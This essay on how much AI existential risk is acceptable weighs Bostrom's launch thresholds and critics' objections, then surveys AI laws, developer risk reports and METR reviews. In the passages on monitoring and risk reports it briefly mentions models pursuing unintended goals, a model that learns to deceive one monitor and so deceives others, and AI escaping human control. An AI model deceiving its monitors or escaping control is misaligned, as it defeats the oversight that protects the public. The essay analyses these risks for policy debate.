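Jones (2025) reaches a similar view in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, using Covid-19 as a comparison. In the pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones estimates that this risk could justify spending at least 1 per cent of output a year to reduce it, even if future generations are given no weight.

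A rough version of this argument uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). At the OECD's figure of 7.1 million dollars, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 71,000 dollars per person, which is most of a year's American output per head. However, the VSL is estimated from risks about a thousand times smaller, and the money is well spent only if it makes AI safer. Unlike the thresholds, this argument does not require deciding whether to launch, so people who disagree about Bostrom's 97 per cent could still agree on it.

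### Future people and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says Bostrom has greatly influenced his views on AI, calls the new paper's attitude reckless. His first objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view and leaves the alternative for later work.

The threshold for acceptable risk depends heavily on how much weight people give to future lives. Bostrom's older estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives comes to about 1.2 million for each person now alive. If people gave each of those lives a thousandth of the weight of their own, they would count extinction as a loss of about 85,000 years each, on top of their own remaining years. By this rough calculation, the threshold would fall from 97 per cent to about 1.6 per cent (1,360 ÷ 86,800). If they gave future lives full weight, it would be about 0.0016 per cent. These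 figures assume that humanity would have that long future without superintelligence, but other dangers might prevent it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

In replies to critics online, Bostrom has said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that he thinks it is worth working through because it may be part of a sounder view. He adds that voters and governments pay little attention to people who might live thousands of years from now. His critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive has a good life. Surveys give both sides some support, since most people think extinction would be bad but few give much weight to the lost generations.

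Häggström also finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. His objection weakens the surgery comparison, because a patient decides about their own body, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people. American polls suggest that most respondents want development slowed or halted. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

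People also have different interests. With 3 per cent discounting, the threshold is about 87 per cent for someone with five years left and about 31 per cent for someone with 70. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He argues that a society which gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore move faster. That follows only if the worst-off would choose the gamble, and nobody has asked them whether they would.

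People also care about each other. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom replies that her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers, so such concerns roughly cancel out. This reply covers affection between living people, but not the preferences of someone who simply wants humanity to continue, or who wants to live in a world they can understand.

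### Other routes to a longer life

The simplest model compares superintelligence with 40 more years of ordinary life, but medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. If research on ageing gave people 200 more years, the highest acceptable risk from launching superintelligence would fall from 44 to about 12 per cent, with 3 per cent discounting. Critics complain that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case and gives no probability for it. His paper does say that if treatments for ageing were on the way, it would be reasonable to wait much longer. For example, if age-related decline fell by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay does now.

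Bostrom has since agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, but points out that progress has been slow. He says the same of cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks existing methods may already preserve people well enough, yet hardly anyone signs up. Others have suggested making humans more intelligent first, so that they could solve the safety problem themselves. These routes would not expose everyone to extinction, but they might take decades, and people would keep dying in the meantime.

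Some people may not want to live for 1,400 years. Häggström suspects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Many religious traditions warn against seeking immortality, and some people would find a world remade by superintelligence almost as unwelcome as the end of the world.

Bostrom considers the view that about 70 years is enough for a full life. He agrees that this would favour a much later launch, because the old would have little to gain and the young would have a lot to lose. But he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to live another year, but only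 weak evidence about whether they want to live for centuries. Still, people who turned out not to want centuries could presumably stop, so a longer life need not be a burden.

Advanced AI could have outcomes other than success or extinction. An AI that obeyed a small group might leave everyone else permanently powerless, which some critics think could be worse than death. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would raise the tolerable chance of building one. But that chance should fall if some survivors would be better off dead.

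### Curiosity as a benefit

Some people would accept extra risk because they value what a powerful AI might discover or simply want to witness it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, quantified this attitude in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

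A 2 per cent chance of death shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by an average of 0.8 years, so Aaronson would in effect give up about ten months of life for the answers. One person can reasonably make that choice out of curiosity, but that doesn't entitle them to make it for other people. For the whole world, a 2 per cent chance of extinction means about 165 million expected deaths, as many as all ordinary causes produce in two years and eight months.

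Readers mistook the figure for a forecast. Aaronson explained in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that it was the risk he would accept, not an estimate of the actual risk. He did separately estimate a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured continuing with extreme caution. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he admitted that he had not seen as far ahead as they had and said that the least he could do was update his views.

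Elon Musk has expressed a looser version of the same feeling. At the launch of Grok 4, a chatbot made by his company xAI, he asked whether such intelligence would be bad or good for humanity and predicted that it would most likely be good (Fortune, 2025). He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He did not say how much risk he would accept, and reconciling oneself to a danger is different from choosing it. But Musk runs a company that builds these systems, so his attitude affects other people's chances of survival in a way that a spectator's would not.

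### Betting everything at once

To support his case, Aaronson argued that anti-nuclear campaigners who felt sure they were saving the world had prolonged its dependence on fossil fuels. In Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Scott Alexander agrees about nuclear power but thinks AI is a different kind of bet.

His argument starts with a gambler in a casino who has 1,000 dollars and can bet any amount each day on a coin toss, double or nothing. The gambler guesses right 75 per cent of the time. Each dollar bet returns 1.50 on average, so betting everything every time gives the highest average winnings, about 7,600 dollars after five days. But the gambler has a 76 per cent chance of having lost everything by then (1 − 0.75⁵), and after 50 days ruin is almost certain. In this game the Kelly criterion, a rule from the mathematics of gambling, is to bet half the money each time. The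 gambler's wealth then typically grows by about 14 per cent a day, and no single loss can wipe it out.

Alexander thinks that science and technology are bets with excellent odds, and that society should take them as long as it risks losing much less than everything. Society recovered from leaded petrol and thalidomide. If the world tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, some people would die in accidents and the rest would be much better off. If it tried ten technologies that each had an even chance of destroying the world, the chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024. Alexander thinks people should judge advanced AI differently from risks they can recover from, but he does not conclude that nobody should ever build it, and he finds a world that never tries it depressing.

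The Kelly criterion gives the best result for someone with log utility, but a gambler who valued every dollar equally should bet everything each time. Alexander's conclusion therefore depends partly on the curvature of the utility function, as the economists' results do. His even odds are only an illustration, and many people would put the danger much lower. But small risks add up. At Aaronson's 2 per cent, a civilisation that took 35 such gambles would have about an even chance of surviving them all (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

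Bostrom would reply that declining the bet is also a gamble, because pandemics, wars and old age would continue, and that one success might make later gambles safer or unnecessary. If he is right, there could be only one gamble, and its odds would matter much more than its place in a series. But a developer that survived one risky launch might take it as evidence that the next would be safe, and keep betting.

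## What level of AI risk do laws and developers accept?

A legal limit on risk could stop a developer from repeatedly taking dangerous risks. Britain's safety regulator has written such limits for reactors and factories. As of December 2026, none of the main laws and pledges on advanced AI sets a maximum chance of an AI catastrophe that a developer may impose on other people. Several include numbers, but these measure things like computing power or the size of a disaster.

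### Europe lets developers choose

The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act treats a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) as posing "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a "voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so developers may comply in other ways.

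Under Commitment 4 of the code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign promise to set their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, judge whether their model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to keep developing or selling it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable, based on what a model can do, and set before any release decision. Developers should release a model only when every systemic risk is at a level they have defined as acceptable.

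Setting the criteria early helps because a company with a finished model and impatient customers has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. But two developers could sign the same code and accept very different risks. One might refuse to release a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while another might refuse only if the model can design a new one. The code has no figure that an official could hold a developer to if the developer's limit seemed too loose.

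### Numbers in American, British and Chinese rules

California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they judge whether a model could contribute to one, but the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability.

Official guidance elsewhere has been looser. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a 2023 British policy paper recommends limits on risk only in general terms, and that the American standards agency NIST tells companies to define "risk tolerances" but gives little guidance on how. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. China's 2024 technical standard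 for public chatbots does set pass marks, including a requirement that a model refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions it should not answer. That requirement concerns content and has no direct link to anyone's chance of dying.

In the United States, the newest commitments are those in the White House accord that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies for four layers of control:

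- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The safety accord between the White House and major AI developers creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the American approach as self-regulation.

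Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to hold a first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These commitments are all procedural, so an auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but the accord sets no common level of risk to check them against.

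| Rule or pledge | Number in it | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Computing power for training |
| California's 2025 law | 50 people or 1 billion dollars | Size of a catastrophe |
| Chinese chatbot standard, 2024 | 95% refusals | Answers to forbidden questions |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | None for acceptable risk | – |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None for acceptable risk | – |
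| White House accord, 2026 | None for acceptable risk | – |

### Proposals for a numerical limit

In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler and colleagues call on regulators and companies to start setting limits on risk itself. Two other kinds of threshold are already in use. A compute threshold depends on how much computing power went into training a model. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. They consider it the best standard in principle but the hardest to apply.

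They suggest using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. As a made-up example, suppose regulators let a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Five groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The model may then raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 50,000 (1/10,000 ÷ 5), an increase of one fifth. The developer would need extra safeguards for any model that exceeded this limit. If 50 groups are trying, the limit falls to a fiftieth of each group's original chance. A developer can measure how much a model helps, but governments are more likely to know how many groups are trying.

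Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators copy their risk limits from other industries, and that many have settled on a one in a million risk of death a year for an individual. They agree much less about large accidents, and the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. A regulator who copied one of these figures for AI could therefore justify almost any limit in a 100,000-fold range. Shipping regulators instead worked out how much benefit should outweigh one death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

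The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared AI with nuclear power, where operators must show by calculation that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before they may run a plant. He thinks developers of AI that could escape human control should have to make a similar case to a stricter standard, because the loss could be far greater.

Whether advanced AI met a legal limit on risk would depend heavily on which estimate a regulator used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts two estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 per cent. Spread over 30 years, that is about 950 deaths per 100,000 people a year, slightly more than the average American's risk of dying from all other causes and about 95 times the British limit for members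 of the public. A panel of experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2 per cent by 2050, or about 0.08 per cent a year. If that catastrophe killed one person in ten, each person's risk would be about 8 in 100,000 a year, just below the British limit.

### No record of deaths to count

Estimates differ this much partly because there have been no AI catastrophes to count, and their absence so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were p, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴. The four years since ChatGPT's release therefore rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only yearly chances above about 53 per cent. Showing in the same way that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have changed long before then.

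Aviation has found a way around a similar problem. Under American rules, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody test-flies a new aircraft for that long before approving it, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This method requires known failure rates and parts that fail independently. Koessler and colleagues point out that people have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Independence is also doubtful for AI monitors, because a model that had learned to deceive one might deceive the others.

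This is a strong objection to letting a single estimate decide whether a launch goes ahead, and Koessler and colleagues accept it. They also worry that a binding limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates, and suggest splitting a risk into steps and having separate assessors judge each one. But the missing record is a weaker objection to having any limit. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, and a written figure would let other people see and dispute it.

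### Why developers use capability thresholds

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies built on capability thresholds. These thresholds are practical because developers can test what a model can do, but nobody can test the chance that it will help cause a disaster. For example, a developer can give a model a set of hacking problems and count how many it solves, and two testers will usually get similar results.

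Passing or failing the test does little to settle how much risk is acceptable. In the policies Koessler and colleagues looked at, companies seemed to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but mostly not how likely that harm was. A company may release a model that crosses a threshold once it has added safeguards, so somebody still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Thresholds for different hazards may also correspond to very different levels of risk, for example if a developer is strict about biological weapons and lenient about AI that acts on its own.

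Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that a precautionary rule that considers one release at a time may never apply, because each slightly more advanced model adds very little to the chance of extinction, even when the releases together are dangerous. Britain's limit on the risk from a factory avoids this problem because it covers everything that happens there in a year.

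Companies can also change their own policies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about the third version of Anthropic's policy. Calvin said it dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk, whatever its rivals did. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. That may be right for a company whose rivals have made no such promise, but a limit that a company can drop under competitive pressure gives the public little protection.

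### How a risk comes to be "low"

Since the policies give no probabilities, companies describe the remaining risk in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

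Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout its behaviour. Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In everyday English, these phrases could mean a 1 in 50 chance of such a model and a 60 per cent chance of preventing the harm. If the model would otherwise cause a catastrophe, that leaves a 0.8 per cent chance of one (0.02 × 0.4). The phrases could also mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a model and an 80 per cent chance of preventing the harm, which leaves 0.02 per cent, a risk 40 times smaller.

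METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these judgements. The table shows its main conclusions.

| Anthropic's report | Hazard | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI that automates research | Very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | Low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because of limited capabilities |
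| August 2026 | AI that automates research | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR (2026) found that the February report relied on a survey of how staff used the company's model, that the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests later suggested that the model could not automate a major field of research, as did the lack of any public report of it doing so.

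In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached their conclusion in much the same way in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was low, chiefly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

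A risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities stops being valid when capabilities improve, and they are improving quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year ago. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR still thought the risk of catastrophe was low.

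The reviews also depend on what the company lets reviewers see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so outsiders must take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

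In September, Amodei promised METR or a similar group lasting access like an employee's, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also notes that METR has disclosed close social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR has nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times, so its reviews are more than a formality, but it can't stop a launch.

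### Proposals to slow down

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted these measures.

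Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because rivals and Anthropic's smaller projects would keep working. In the most favourable case for haste, superintelligence would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that happen each day, so a three-day delay would mean about 510,000 more deaths, or 0.006 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.006 percentage points. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic achieves in the six weeks, which nobody has estimated.

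The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options, and a lower figure means a better model.

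Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards kinds of training it does not measure. Even with a perfect measure of capability, companies would still have to agree on what counts as "adequate" safeguards, which again means deciding how much risk to accept.

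### Who agreed to the risk?

Britain allows a higher risk for workers than for the public. Staff at AI companies, like other workers, have chosen their jobs, but an AI catastrophe would also kill everyone else, who never agreed to the risk. A regulator who followed the British approach would therefore have to apply the stricter public limit.

The people who decide may also have more to gain from AI. In Jones's model, someone with log utility should accept a one-off risk of death of up to 28 per cent if their consumption would rise tenfold for life (ln 10 ÷ (6 + ln 10), where 6 is Jones's starting value for a year of life), but only 1.6 per cent if it would rise by a tenth. With a utility curvature of 2, the figures are 13 and 1.5 per cent. The gap between the two would be smaller if the first person were a founder already so rich that more money mattered little, and larger if AI brought most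 people no gain.

Money is probably not the main reason. Amodei defends working at the frontier as a way to lead a "race to the top", in which a careful company raises standards across the industry. The argument has some force, since the other developers would carry on if a cautious one dropped out. But suppose a company believes that a rival will launch a system with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that it can launch first with an 8 per cent chance. By its own estimate, launching first makes the world safer, but it also exposes everyone else to an 8 per cent risk that they might have refused. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies measure their risk against what competitors are about to do, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

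A limit that binds every developer would remove that excuse, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set one. They suggest that regulators consult the public, as American nuclear regulators did for their safety goals in 1983. But a government consults mainly its own citizens, so more than nine-tenths of the people exposed to the risk would have no say in an American limit on AI.
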